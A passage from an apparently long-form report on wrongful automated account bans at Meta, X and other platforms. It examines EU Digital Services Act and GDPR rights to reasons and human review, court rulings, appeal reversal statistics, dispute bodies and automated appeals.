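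Users who weren't hacked often have to guess which post was the problem. Lucia, who is 21, wondered if it was a photograph of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops, because she thought they looked younger. Rachel Froio, who owns a chicken-wing restaurant in Massachusetts, suspected a video of her staff that she had captioned "love these kids", according to Boston 25 News. Both guesses fit research on classifiers that react to surface features, but Meta did not confirm either one.

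The role of automation is also usually a guess. Levi Beers, an American whose Facebook account Meta closed in January 2026, wrote in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) that his ban and appeal "appear to reflect" automated decisions without meaningful human review. He may well be right, since software closes most Facebook accounts. Ryan's supporters could have assumed the same about his appeal, but according to the BBC, a person decided it.

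In the clearest confirmed case, Meta deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings on 17 October 2026, a day of nationwide protests against President Trump led by the movement. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed automated systems that take down accounts with very high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that he later said the spike in activity was mainly in the account's "reading" behaviour and that the automated action was "clearly taken in error".

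Critics suspected political censorship. Meta's explanation is plausible, because limits on activity are a common defence against bots and a protest account would have been unusually busy that day. But Stone gave two different explanations of the trigger, and only Meta has the logs. The Oversight Board said that the account should have been in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives prominent accounts additional review, and that this would probably have prevented the mistake. A user with a few hundred followers would not have had that protection or an apology from a spokesman.

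### Meta's replies and how to test them

Meta has mostly declined to discuss individual bans. In 2025 it denied any wider problem on Facebook or Instagram, BBC News reported. It may have meant only that its error rate was normal, but wrongful bans can rise sharply at a normal error rate if Meta closes more accounts. For example, if 2% of closures under its child-exploitation rules were wrongful, an increase from 100,000 to 400,000 closures a month would raise wrongful bans from 2,000 to 8,000. Meta itself explains that more enforcement produces more mistakes even when precision is stable.

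Something like this could have happened in 2025. In July Meta announced "aggressive action" that included removing 635,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts over sexualized comments and images relating to children. BBC News found that Meta changed its child-exploitation policy three times that summer, all after 17 July. Those changes can't explain bans in May and June, but they make it harder to compare the months before and after.

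To check Meta's denial, outsiders would need monthly counts of account closures, appeals and restorations under each rule, starting well before April 2025. Independent reviewers would also need to judge a random sample of closures, with access to the posts and messages that led to each one and any signs that the account had been hacked. The counts should list restorations after press enquiries separately, because these depend on which users reached a reporter.

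Meta gave a different defence in July 2026, when spokesman Daniel Roberts told the New York Times that the company's new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five people the Times had asked about. The Next Web's report gives both percentages for moderation in general, with no separate figure for account bans. The percentages also don't compare the new tools with the older ones that banned those five people. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, making about 15% more decisions would bring the total number of mistakes back to the same level.

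Roberts's statement about older tools helps Meta's critics by confirming that software was behind these five bans, but it does not establish who or what handled the appeals. Records of which system flagged each account, who or what ordered the closure, and who or what refused the appeal would show how both the bans and the appeals were decided. Meta must have at least some of these records, or Roberts could not have made the statement.

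Press cases can't establish the rate of wrongful bans, because nobody knows what share of all bans they represent. Only some of the 500 people who contacted the BBC had been accused of child exploitation. Even if all 500 were innocent and their accounts were among the 635,000 that Meta announced, they would make up less than 0.1% of that total. The true share of wrongful bans could be about that low if nearly every victim contacted the BBC, or many times higher if very few did. Petition signatures don't provide a reliable count either, since people can sign without having lost an account.

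Some complainants may have broken the rules. A reporter can see someone's public posts but usually not the private message or deleted image that Meta acted on, and a person who had shared abuse material would have a strong reason to deny it.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

In June 2026, the Oversight Board decided the case of the man who posted bullseye images of a journalist. His case was nearly the opposite of those reported in the press, because Meta chose it for the Board to review, people made the decision to ban him, and the Board agreed that the ban was right.

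When the journalist's contacts at Meta first raised her complaint, the company removed a post that called her a "whore" and gave the account a strike, but left the threats up. Meta found the two bullseye images only after the contacts raised the complaint again. It then closed the account and others that the same man ran. The Board said that anyone without such connections would have had no recourse. The banned users Are interviewed had also concluded that people without such connections could not get an account back.

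The Board also thought the delay was unfair to the man who made the threats, because he would have had more chances to understand the rules and change his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner on his violations. The Board suggested making accounts read-only for a set period, as a penalty between a ban on live broadcasts and permanent closure. The user would be unable to post but would keep the account.

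More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, mostly from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, but Meta closed it because banned users may not open new ones. The Board called many of these experiences anecdotal, but noted that they resembled the complaints it had received since 2020.

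Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. It set out principles for Meta and other platforms:

- **Rules.** Platforms should publish which violations lead to immediate closure and which lead to strikes, with the threshold for each penalty.
- **Reasons.** Users should learn which rule they broke and what part automation or a government request played. They should be able to see and download their record even after a permanent ban.
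- **Appeals.** Users should be able to explain in writing why the decision was wrong. An appeal is not effective if it runs the same case through the same automated process, and people should review borderline cases, above all when one violation is enough for a ban.
- **Threats.** Companies should share information about accounts that make credible threats of serious violence, and give journalists and others at high risk a dedicated way to report them.
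- **Statistics.** Platforms should report how many accounts they close for a single violation, under which rule, and how many through strikes, with breakdowns by region and language. They should also say how many closures followed government requests and how many accounts they referred to the police.

The statistics would supply part of the missing denominator. Meta says it already reports account restrictions in its EU transparency reports, but those reports leave out most of its users. Even a worldwide count would not show how many closures were mistakes, and the Board's list doesn't include appeals, restorations or an error rate measured from a random sample.

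Board member Suzanne Nossel told WMAR-2 News that the Board had asked Meta for years to let it examine account closures (*Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?*). As of the June decision, the Board still had no authority to hear appeals from banned users such as Ryan and Ault. Another member, Michael McConnell, wrote that many bans were "not only inexplicable: unexplained", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

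Meta also referred the account case that the Board announced on 2 December. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes a closed Instagram account with a racial slur in its name, a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders, and no other content. Two users had reported the account, and a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules. The account's owner never appealed.

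## Legal rights to reasons and to a human decision

Yassmine Boussihmed, the dress-shop owner in Eindhoven whose Instagram account Meta closed in April 2025, had legal rights that most banned users in the United States lack. The Digital Services Act entitled her to an explanation of the ban, including any part that software played in it. She could also complain to Meta, which could not leave the decision on her complaint to software alone. But the Act did not require a person to review her case before Meta closed the account.

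| Step | EU rule | Must a person take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a post or closing an account | Digital Services Act, Article 17: give reasons and disclose automation | No |
| Suspending someone who often posts manifestly illegal content | Digital Services Act, Article 23: warn first and assess the individual case | Not expressly |
| Answering a complaint | Digital Services Act, Article 20(6): qualified staff supervise the decision | Yes |
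| Any solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies |

### Reasons first, a person later

If the mother who posted the paddling-pool photograph lives in France and a classifier removes it, Article 17 requires the platform to send her a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect. According to the law firm BDK Advokati, the statement must include the restriction, the facts the platform considered, its use of automated means, the rule or law it thinks she broke, and how she can contest the decision.

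The notice that Jasmine Ault received in Toronto, which said only that her account didn't follow the rules, would fall well short of this. But the mother would learn little about the software even from a proper statement. The platform has to disclose that it used automation, but not the score, the threshold or what in the picture raised the score. Meta labels its automated decisions as partly automated, which makes even that disclosure hard to interpret.

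Under Article 20 of the *Digital Services Act*, users have at least six months to complain to the platform about a removal or suspension, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and must send the user a reasoned answer either way. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Users can also go to court, or to an outside dispute body whose decisions don't bind the platform.

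The Act therefore requires human involvement when a user complains, but the first decision can be fully automated. The drafters evidently intended this, since Article 17 requires platforms to disclose automated decisions, which would make little sense if the Act forbade them. In the Polish case, the EU Court of Justice likewise accepted that copyright filters could block content automatically, with human review following if a user complains.

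The Act is less clear about how much the person has to do. On a strict reading, someone must read and decide each complaint, but on a looser one, software could draft the answers while qualified staff supervise the system and check some of them. The words "not solely" favour the strict reading, because a decision nobody looked at rests on software alone, however well staff supervise the system. The Act's preamble also refers to human review. But the Act doesn't specify how long a review should take or what the reviewer must see. Even so, Article 20(6) goes further than Meta's promise of March 2026, because it covers removed posts as well as closed accounts.

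### Who gets a warning

Article 23 requires a platform to warn users before suspending them for frequently posting manifestly illegal content. Under the text adopted by the Council of the European Union, platforms must assess each case individually, considering how many such items the user posted, what share of the user's posts they made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. Software can count posts and calculate shares but is poorly suited to judging intention, so the article favours a human decision, though it does not require one.

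Article 23's warning requirement does not protect many banned users. The article covers *manifestly illegal* content, so it does not require a platform to warn users before closing their accounts for breaking its own rules. The preamble also leaves platforms free to take stricter measures over serious crimes such as child sexual abuse material. If software mistakes a mother's photograph for abuse material, she can lose her account without a warning, although she could have cleared up the mistake.

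The same article requires platforms to warn people who frequently file manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a reasonable time. This keeps nuisance complaints out of the queue, but a platform that wrongly rejects someone's appeals and counts them as manifestly unfounded could then refuse to process her later ones.

### When a ban counts as a significant decision

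The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, directly restricts the first decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, the EU Court of Justice treated this as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects.

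There is a good case that a permanent ban is covered. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities list cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect, and closing an account ends the user's contract with the platform. For other effects, the relevant factors are whether the decision lasts, shuts people out of something, or substantially changes their circumstances or choices. A decision that cuts a shop owner off from their clients would probably qualify, but the removal of a single joke probably wouldn't. A removal for child exploitation is harder to classify, because losing one photograph is minor but being reported to the police is not.

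Under Article 22's three exceptions, a platform may decide automatically if the decision is necessary for a contract with the user, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the user has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis, since accepting long terms of service at sign-up is hardly explicit consent to automated bans. Legal authorization is also doubtful for most bans, because a duty to remove illegal posts quickly doesn't authorize software to also close the account.

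The contract exception fits platforms best. They can argue that they couldn't offer a usable service to hundreds of millions of people without software that shuts out spammers automatically. That argument is convincing for a million new bot accounts but much less so for a 20-year-old account closed over one photograph, because the platform could hide the photograph at once and have a person decide about the account the next day. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that the contract exception applies even if a person could have made the decision, which would weaken this objection considerably.

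A platform that relies on the GDPR's contract or consent exception must still let the user obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The result is much like that under the Digital Services Act, where software decides first and a person reviews the decision on request. The GDPR adds the most protection where no exception applies, because an automated account ban is then unlawful even if the user broke the rules.

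Britain has moved further towards allowing automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions if the company tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These provisions took effect in February 2026. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation. A user in Britain therefore has a weaker argument than one in the EU that software should not have made the decision to ban them.

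### Danny Mekić's invisible account

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, reposted on X a news item about criticism of EU plans to combat child sexual abuse material. The item contained the term "child pornography", according to NL Times. X's software flagged the post under the company's policy against child abuse, and X restricted his account so that other users could no longer find it. This is a *shadow ban*, a restriction that the platform doesn't tell the user about. Mekić learned of it from people who had searched for him.

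He asked X for his data on 13 and 15 October, and X responded on 14 November. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that he found the response inadequate and petitioned the court three days later. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on two separate claims one day apart in July 2024.

On 4 July the court ordered X to explain the automated decision, including the factors behind it, or pay €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. The court relied on Article 22 of the GDPR and on Article 15, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The order suggests that even a hidden restriction that X later lifted can be significant enough for Article 22, so a permanent ban should qualify more easily.

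On 5 July the court found that X had breached the Digital Services Act by not giving Mekić a clear and specific statement of reasons (Article 17) and by not giving users an effective way to reach the company through its Help Centre (Article 12). It ordered X to provide a proper contact point and to pay costs and the compensation Mekić had asked for. But the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court refused to order X to comply with Article 17, because by then X had supplied the information and had placed no new restriction on the account.

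Leerssen (2024) wrote in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case* that, to his knowledge, this was the first ruling on shadow bans under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the Act. The case note *Shadowbanned on X* (2025) explains that Mekić used the European small claims procedure, which is meant for cross-border claims of up to €5,000 and doesn't require a lawyer. This makes the route realistic for other users, at least in principle.

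X challenged the GDPR ruling, and NL Times reported in April 2026 that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had also ruled in favour of Mekić. It took Mekić, an expert in this area of law, two and a half years to establish his right to see how X had handled his data after one repost. A court in Ghent has also ruled against Meta over a shadow ban, finding that the company had not disclosed its automated decision-making, the logic behind it or its likely consequences.

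The two Amsterdam rulings support a right to an explanation much more clearly than a right to a human decision. The court ordered X to reveal how its software had reached the decision, but did not rule that a person had to approve the restriction first.

### The Commission's case against Meta

Being able to complain to a person does little for users who can't explain their complaint. On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users could appeal but apparently couldn't give their reasons or attach evidence, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

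Evidence of this kind can decide a case. Google's reviewers confirmed the ban on the San Francisco father without seeing the nurse's request for the photographs. A reviewer who sees only the paddling-pool picture and the software's flag has little reason to overrule the software.

Infobae's *Meta deberá permitir denunciar contenido ilegal en Facebook e Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta denied breaking the Act and said it had improved its systems since the law took effect. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes a final decision. A final decision against Meta could have brought a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

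The European Commission instead accepted commitments from Meta on 30 November 2026 and made them legally binding. Meta must give EU users a text box to explain their complaint and let them attach up to three files. It has until the end of March 2027 to do this, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta said the changes would give users more detailed options for appealing, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*.

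This part of the case therefore ends without a fine or a final finding that Meta broke the law, though reports differ on whether it has formally ended. EUbusiness says the Commission adopted two closing decisions the same day, while *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, a news agency report carried by TechCentral.ie, says the proceedings will close once Meta has made the changes. The two may be describing different parts of the investigation. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* says other parts continue, including those on deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content.

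The reported commitments on appeals cover what a user can send but not who reads it. Meta could pass text from the text box to a language model as easily as to a human reviewer. Article 20(6) still forbids leaving the decision to the model, but a user has no obvious way to find out whether Meta has done so.

### A hearing before the ban in Germany

Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in one respect in July 2021, before the Digital Services Act existed. It ruled on two cases in which Facebook had deleted posts as hate speech and temporarily suspended the users. The court accepted that Facebook could ban lawful speech under its own rules. But it held that the relevant terms were invalid because they didn't guarantee users a fair procedure, and ordered Facebook to restore the posts.

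The court said that Facebook must tell users about a removal, at least after the fact. Before suspending an account, Facebook must tell the user that it plans to do so, give its reasons, let the user reply, and then decide again. The court allowed exceptions to this prior hearing only in narrowly defined cases.

Under this rule the mother could explain the photograph while she still had her account, unless an exception applied, as one probably would for suspected child abuse. The German court did not require a person to consider her reply. It is also uncertain how far national courts can still demand more of platforms than the Digital Services Act does, since the Act was meant to set uniform rules across the EU.

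### Why banned users lose in American courts

American users who sue over a ban usually lose because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996. Under the law, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Courts regard deciding what to take down as part of publishing, so they apply this protection to removals and bans. A second clause protects a platform that in good faith restricts material it considers objectionable. Neither clause requires the platform to give reasons, hold a hearing or have a human make the decision.

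The First Amendment doesn't help these users either, because it restrains the government and not private companies. A federal appeals court rejected a claim against YouTube on that ground in *Prager University v. Google* (2020). In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the amendment can protect a platform's own choices about which posts to include in its feeds as expression.

Automation may eventually complicate that defence. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful content and the tool determines what is hateful. The Court didn't answer that question. The Texas and Florida laws in the case would also have required large platforms to explain removals to users. The Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts without deciding whether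 a state may impose that duty.

Courts do let some claims based on a specific promise proceed. In 2022 a federal judge let the journalist Alex Berenson pursue a contract claim against Twitter because he said an executive had given him personal assurances about his account. Twitter later settled and reinstated him. Ordinary users rarely have such assurances, and standard terms usually give platforms broad power to close accounts.

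### Is a person at the complaint stage enough?

The EU's arrangement is based on the idea that software can safely make the first decision as long as a person corrects its mistakes when users complain. Speed and volume are two reasons to accept this. The eight large social media platforms reported taking about 794 million actions on their own initiative in the EU in the second half of 2025. If a person reviewed each one for five minutes, the work would take about 73,500 full-time reviewers, and much of what they read would be spam that isn't worth a person's time.

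Users complain about far fewer decisions than platforms make. They contested roughly 165 million decisions over two years, and spending five minutes on each would require about 3,800 full-time reviewers across all the platforms. People who know they posted spam have less reason to complain, so complaints should direct reviewers to the cases where human review is most useful.

That estimate also makes brief reviews harder to excuse. Platforms this large could afford to spend five minutes on each complaint, but Urbina, the California user accused of child sexual exploitation, said Meta refused her appeal in less than a minute. Article 20(6) sets no minimum review time, so a reviewer who glances at a picture and presses a button may satisfy its wording while adding almost nothing to the software's decision.

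Reviewers may also defer to the software. Someone who opens a case already labelled "child exploitation" may look for reasons to confirm the label, especially if wrongly restoring an account would bring more trouble than wrongly refusing to. The press cases can't show how often this happens, though a person did confirm the London teacher's ban a month before Meta apologized for it. A platform could test for deference by hiding the software's decision from reviewers in a random sample of appeals and checking whether they restore many more posts than usual.

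The GDPR is stricter than the Digital Services Act about human reviewers who defer to automated results. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, a decision still falls under Article 22 if the human involvement is only a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a classifier's score could be the automated decision if reviewers almost always follow it, though the Court was not ruling on moderation.

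Even excellent reviewers can't help people who never complain. When YouTube relied more on software in 2020, users appealed only about 3% of removals, so a reviewer who handles complaints would never have seen the other 97% or so. Some of the users who didn't appeal had broken the rules, but others may not have noticed the removal, understood the notice or thought an appeal worthwhile. A complaint also comes too late to prevent some harms. The breast cancer post in Brazil came back after the campaign was over, and a report to the police may stand even after a successful appeal.

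Human review after a complaint is therefore a reasonable safeguard for most single posts, provided that the review is genuine. It is a poor safeguard for permanent bans and accusations of child abuse, where a person could decide before the platform closes the account. The number of closures is a weak objection to reviewing these cases in advance. Facebook closed about 2.2 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding the 98% of closures that presumably involved mostly fake accounts. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 2.2 million in advance would take about 400 full-time reviewers. Real people whom Facebook mistook for bots would be among the excluded 98% and would still depend on a complaint.

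## How much appeals repair

In a hypothetical example, a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts. Users appeal 100 of the removals and the platform reverses 50, so 950 posts stay down. Even if reviewers correctly reversed all 100, the other 900 posts would stay down because nobody appealed their removal.

The table divides the same 1,000 posts by the point at which redress failed, again with invented numbers.

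| What happened | Posts |
|---|---|
| The user never learned of the removal | 200 |
| The user knew but did not appeal | 700 |
| The user appealed but had no way to explain the mistake, and lost | 10 |
| The platform considered the explanation and refused the appeal | 40 |
| The platform restored the post after its audience had gone | 20 |
| The platform restored the post in time | 30 |

The company could truthfully report that half of these appeals succeeded, although it fully repaired only 3% of its mistakes. Only 10% of wronged users appealed and half of their appeals succeeded, so the company reversed, fully or partly, 5% of its wrongful removals (0.1 × 0.5). Better decisions on appeals could at most double that 5%, while getting more wronged users to appeal could raise it up to tenfold.

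### What platforms reverse

Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that EU users contested, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Kieran Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the very large platforms' own reports, counts 17.7 million full or partial reversals among 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, or 39%. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes.

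SHEIN reversed 94% of the decisions that users contested and Google Shopping reversed 90%, compared with 46% at TikTok, 12% at Snapchat and 10% at YouTube. Some marketplace reversals may follow a seller's correction to a listing, in which case the first decision was not a mistake. Leaving out SHEIN, Google Shopping and Amazon lowers the overall reversal rate to about 35%.

These totals combine posts, accounts, advertisements and products. They can also include complaints from people who reported a post that the platform left up, so a reversal sometimes means the platform took something down. Platforms can report these two kinds of appeal separately. *Report Appeals*, from Tumblr's parent company Automattic, counts appeals about past reports separately from appeals by users the company sanctioned.

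For three platforms, the complaints can be compared with the number of actions each platform took on its own initiative, using counts that Trujillo and colleagues compiled.

| July–December 2025 | Own-initiative actions | Complaints | Complaints per 100 actions | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0 | 7.1 million |
| YouTube, with advertisements | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.0 | 670,000 |
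| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 131,000 | 0.7 | 15,000 |

The platforms' own precision figures give an estimate of how many mistakes these reversals left uncorrected. If YouTube's figures held for all its actions, about 5.9 million were wrongful, and complaints corrected at most 11% of them. The same calculation for Snapchat gives about 1.2 million wrongful actions, of which complaints corrected about 1%. Both estimates are rough, because the precision figures are supposed to describe only automated systems and Snapchat's accuracy figures are inconsistent. But they suggest that the invented example, with 5% reversed, is not unreasonably pessimistic.

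TikTok's reported precision of 97.6% implies about 6.2 million wrongful actions, yet it reversed 7.1 million decisions. Both figures can be right only if at least 13% of the reversals corrected no wrongful action. Some probably didn't, since they may have involved reported posts, restored content as a goodwill gesture, or undone actions from before July. But if the share were exactly 13%, every wronged TikTok user would have had to complain and win. TikTok's precision across all its actions is most likely lower than on the already flagged material that it seems to have tested.

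### Users who never get a hearing

If a platform hides a restriction, as X did with the one it placed on Danny Mekić's account, the user can't contest it until somebody notices it. Platforms also stop processing complaints from some users who complain often, which the Digital Services Act allows if the complaints are manifestly unfounded. By Maynard's count, platforms did this 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025. YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of those cases, more than one for every five complaints it received.

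Spammers who appeal every removal could account for most of these suspensions. But YouTube also had the lowest reversal rate of the platforms above, and the suspensions make that rate harder to interpret. If YouTube rejects too many valid appeals, some of the users it suspends over their complaints will have had good cases. A reviewer could check this by reexamining a random sample of the complaints that led to suspensions.

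In a preliminary finding, the European Commission objected that Meta's appeal forms keep some users from making their case. Ireland's media regulator had referred dozens of user complaints to that investigation, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

*‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, a study based on interviews with banned users, compares the system to an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge". Overturn rates miss some banned users, because a broken form or a rejected identity document can prevent them from filing an appeal.

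### Disputes outside the platform

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act also lets users in the EU ask an independent body to review a platform's decision. They can apply when a platform restricts their content or account, or when it leaves up something they reported. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine certified bodies in eight countries. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin. Each body chooses which languages and subjects it handles.

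Applying is free at most of these bodies, and platforms pay for the procedure. Hungary's body charges a nominal fee and works only in Hungarian. Under the Act, a body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage with the body in good faith.

Few people use this route. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had refused. One likely reason is that people don't know about the option. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, called such bodies "Europe's best-kept secret" in its first report. A network of these bodies asked TikTok in July 2025 to tell users about them more clearly, and TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year. The network asked again in December and got no reply.

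Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that ended with a decision in that half-year. Maynard wonders whether stronger cases reach this stage or whether platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions. A more important reason is probably that platforms often send the dispute body no content to review, so it finds for the user by default.

Readers can separate the two kinds of decision using the latest report from Appeals Centre Europe, published in May 2026 and covering April 2025 to March 2026. The default figures for the three kinds of dispute are approximate, and the figure for accounts is the total minus the other two.

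| Dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| Posts left up | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| All | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The Centre found for the user in 88% of its decisions, including defaults, close to the 85.5% rate for all bodies. Among the cases it reviewed, the rate was 59%, a figure that includes complaints about posts that platforms had left up. The rate was 52% for people whose own posts had been removed and 35% for people who had lost an account.

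Even the 52% is not an error rate, because the sample depends on who complains and on whether the platforms send the Centre the content it needs to review each case. Platforms may send the cases they expect to win, or just the ones they can find.

A default doesn't show that the platform was wrong, and it leaves the user without an explanation. In account disputes, the Centre asks the platform for the last item that supposedly broke a rule. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't locate it, or send the profile's short biography instead. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible account disputes.

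A YouTube spokesperson said in 2025 that the company was withholding user data because the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive it, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since agreed on how to share the data, and YouTube has sent its first cases.

People accused of the worst violations have even less help. The Centre doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation or copyright. If a platform classifies the paddling-pool photograph as abuse material, the mother can't take her case there. Hungary's body also turned away people who had lost accounts after a hack, because it found no separate decision to challenge. User Rights rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases as inadmissible, and about half of those rejected fell outside Article 21.

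Even a successful appeal may change nothing. User Rights measured how often complainants got what they wanted, either because the platform gave way early or because it followed a decision in their favour. The rate was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta's platforms. Inadmissible cases and weak complaints could explain part of a low rate, but not the difference in how platforms responded. Eder and colleagues use a second measure, which also counts decisions in the platform's favour. They report that the outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases.

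There is reason to distrust the dispute bodies' own numbers. Users choose where to take a dispute and the platform pays, so a body that often finds for users may attract more business. Appeals Centre Europe also has a link to Meta. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* notes that the centre began with a grant from the trust that Meta set up to fund the Oversight Board. The centre sided with the platform in almost two-thirds of the account cases it could review, so its reasoned decisions don't look like those of a body that simply pleases complainants.

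### When software hears the appeal

An appeal that reruns the same classifier on the same post with the same threshold can't correct a mistake. Meta's automatic refusal to restore the Al-Shifa hospital video was close to this kind of appeal. A second model can help if it doesn't fail on the same posts as the first.

As a hypothetical example, suppose users appeal 10,000 removals, of which 1,000 were wrongful. Suppose also that, in tests on ordinary posts, the second model clears 95% of harmless posts and confirms 95% of violations.

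| Second model's errors | Wrongful removals restored | Violations restored by mistake | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the first model's | 950 | 450 | 14% |
| Partly shared: it clears only 40% of the posts that misled the first model | 400 | 450 | 8.5% |
| Identical, with the same threshold | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The company's 95% test result would be the same in the first two rows. But an appeal depends on the second model's accuracy on posts that the first model got wrong, a group selected for being unusually confusing. If a company switched from the first arrangement to the second, its overturn rate would fall, and it might conclude that its removals had improved.

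Buying the second model from another developer may not be enough, since the three companies' models in the Korean test were often wrong on the same cases. Using new information is more promising. The first classifier had only the picture of the child in the pool, but a second model could also consider the mother's explanation and her other posts. For a hacked account, software could check the login records for signs that someone else posted the image, which the image classifier could not detect.

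Dishonest users can also submit false information in an appeal. Written explanations are easier to fake than login records. Anyone who posts abuse material can write that it shows their own child on a hot day, so a model that accepts such explanations will restore material that should stay down.

Human reviewers can make the same errors as the software, as the London teacher's case suggests. A language model that reads a whole explanation may do better than a reviewer who spends twenty seconds on it. The choice between human and automated review is becoming more pressing at Meta, which has cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly 5,900, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks (2026), which cites Meta's transparency reports.

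A platform could let software grant appeals but never refuse them. If the second model assigns a very high probability that a removal was wrong, the software restores the post at once, and people review the other appeals. In the first row of the table, this would leave 8,600 of the 10,000 appeals for people, so it saves little time unless many appeals are valid. It would also restore 450 violations, which is tolerable for mild insults but not for abuse images. Article 20(6) makes no exception for appeals that software grants, though a user who wins has little reason to object.

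A platform could test whether automated appeals work by giving a random sample of them to a careful panel, without showing it the software's decisions. The panel's verdicts would show what share of the wrongful removals the second model restored. The overturn rate alone can't show that, as the table demonstrates.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

Appeals are also meant to make moderation more acceptable to the people it affects. *User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for moderation staff, lists giving users a voice as one of the purposes of appeals.

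*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, reports a large online experiment that compared several designs for appealing an automated decision with having no appeal. None of the designs made people find the decision fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control, than having no appeal did.

The lack of a detectable improvement surprised the researchers, and it counts against the idea that adding an appeal form will by itself make people accept automated removals. The designs may still have had an effect that the study did not detect. The result also doesn't show how many mistakes appeals correct, because people's satisfaction with a procedure may not reflect how many wrongly removed posts it restores.

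A follow-up study, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), asked participants to design better ways of contesting decisions. Their proposals fell under representation, better communication and compassion, but the project did not test whether these would change how fair a decision seems. The dispute bodies' experience gives some support to the call for better communication. Eder and colleagues argue that a well-reasoned decision helps even a losing user judge whether a court case is worth the money, which a default decision can't do.

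### Four kinds of repair

Platforms routinely restore posts and accounts after successful appeals, but the user regains less the longer the appeal takes. Suppose a post's potential audience halves every day, whether or not the post is visible. If the platform removes the post immediately and restores it after three days, the post loses 87.5% of the views it would have had. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, by which time almost nobody would be looking for a news post.

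The delay matters less for work that keeps its value, such as a portfolio picture. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained to the Centre about an artistic nude that Facebook had removed, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules required. The Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

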